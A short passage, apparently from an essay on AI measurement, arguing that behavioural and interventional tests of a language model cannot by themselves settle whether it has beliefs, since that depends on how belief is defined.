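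Finally, a model could pass every test without settling the philosophical dispute over whether it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their predictions and still deny that the model believes anything. Lin describes a theory on which a measure is valid only if the property exists in the thing measured and changes in the property cause changes in the score. Implanting facts in a model or changing its internal states can provide evidence about what causes the score to change. Whether the state this reveals is a belief depends on the definition of belief. If a belief requires a speaker whom others can hold responsible, comparing ratings with bookings will not show that the model has one.
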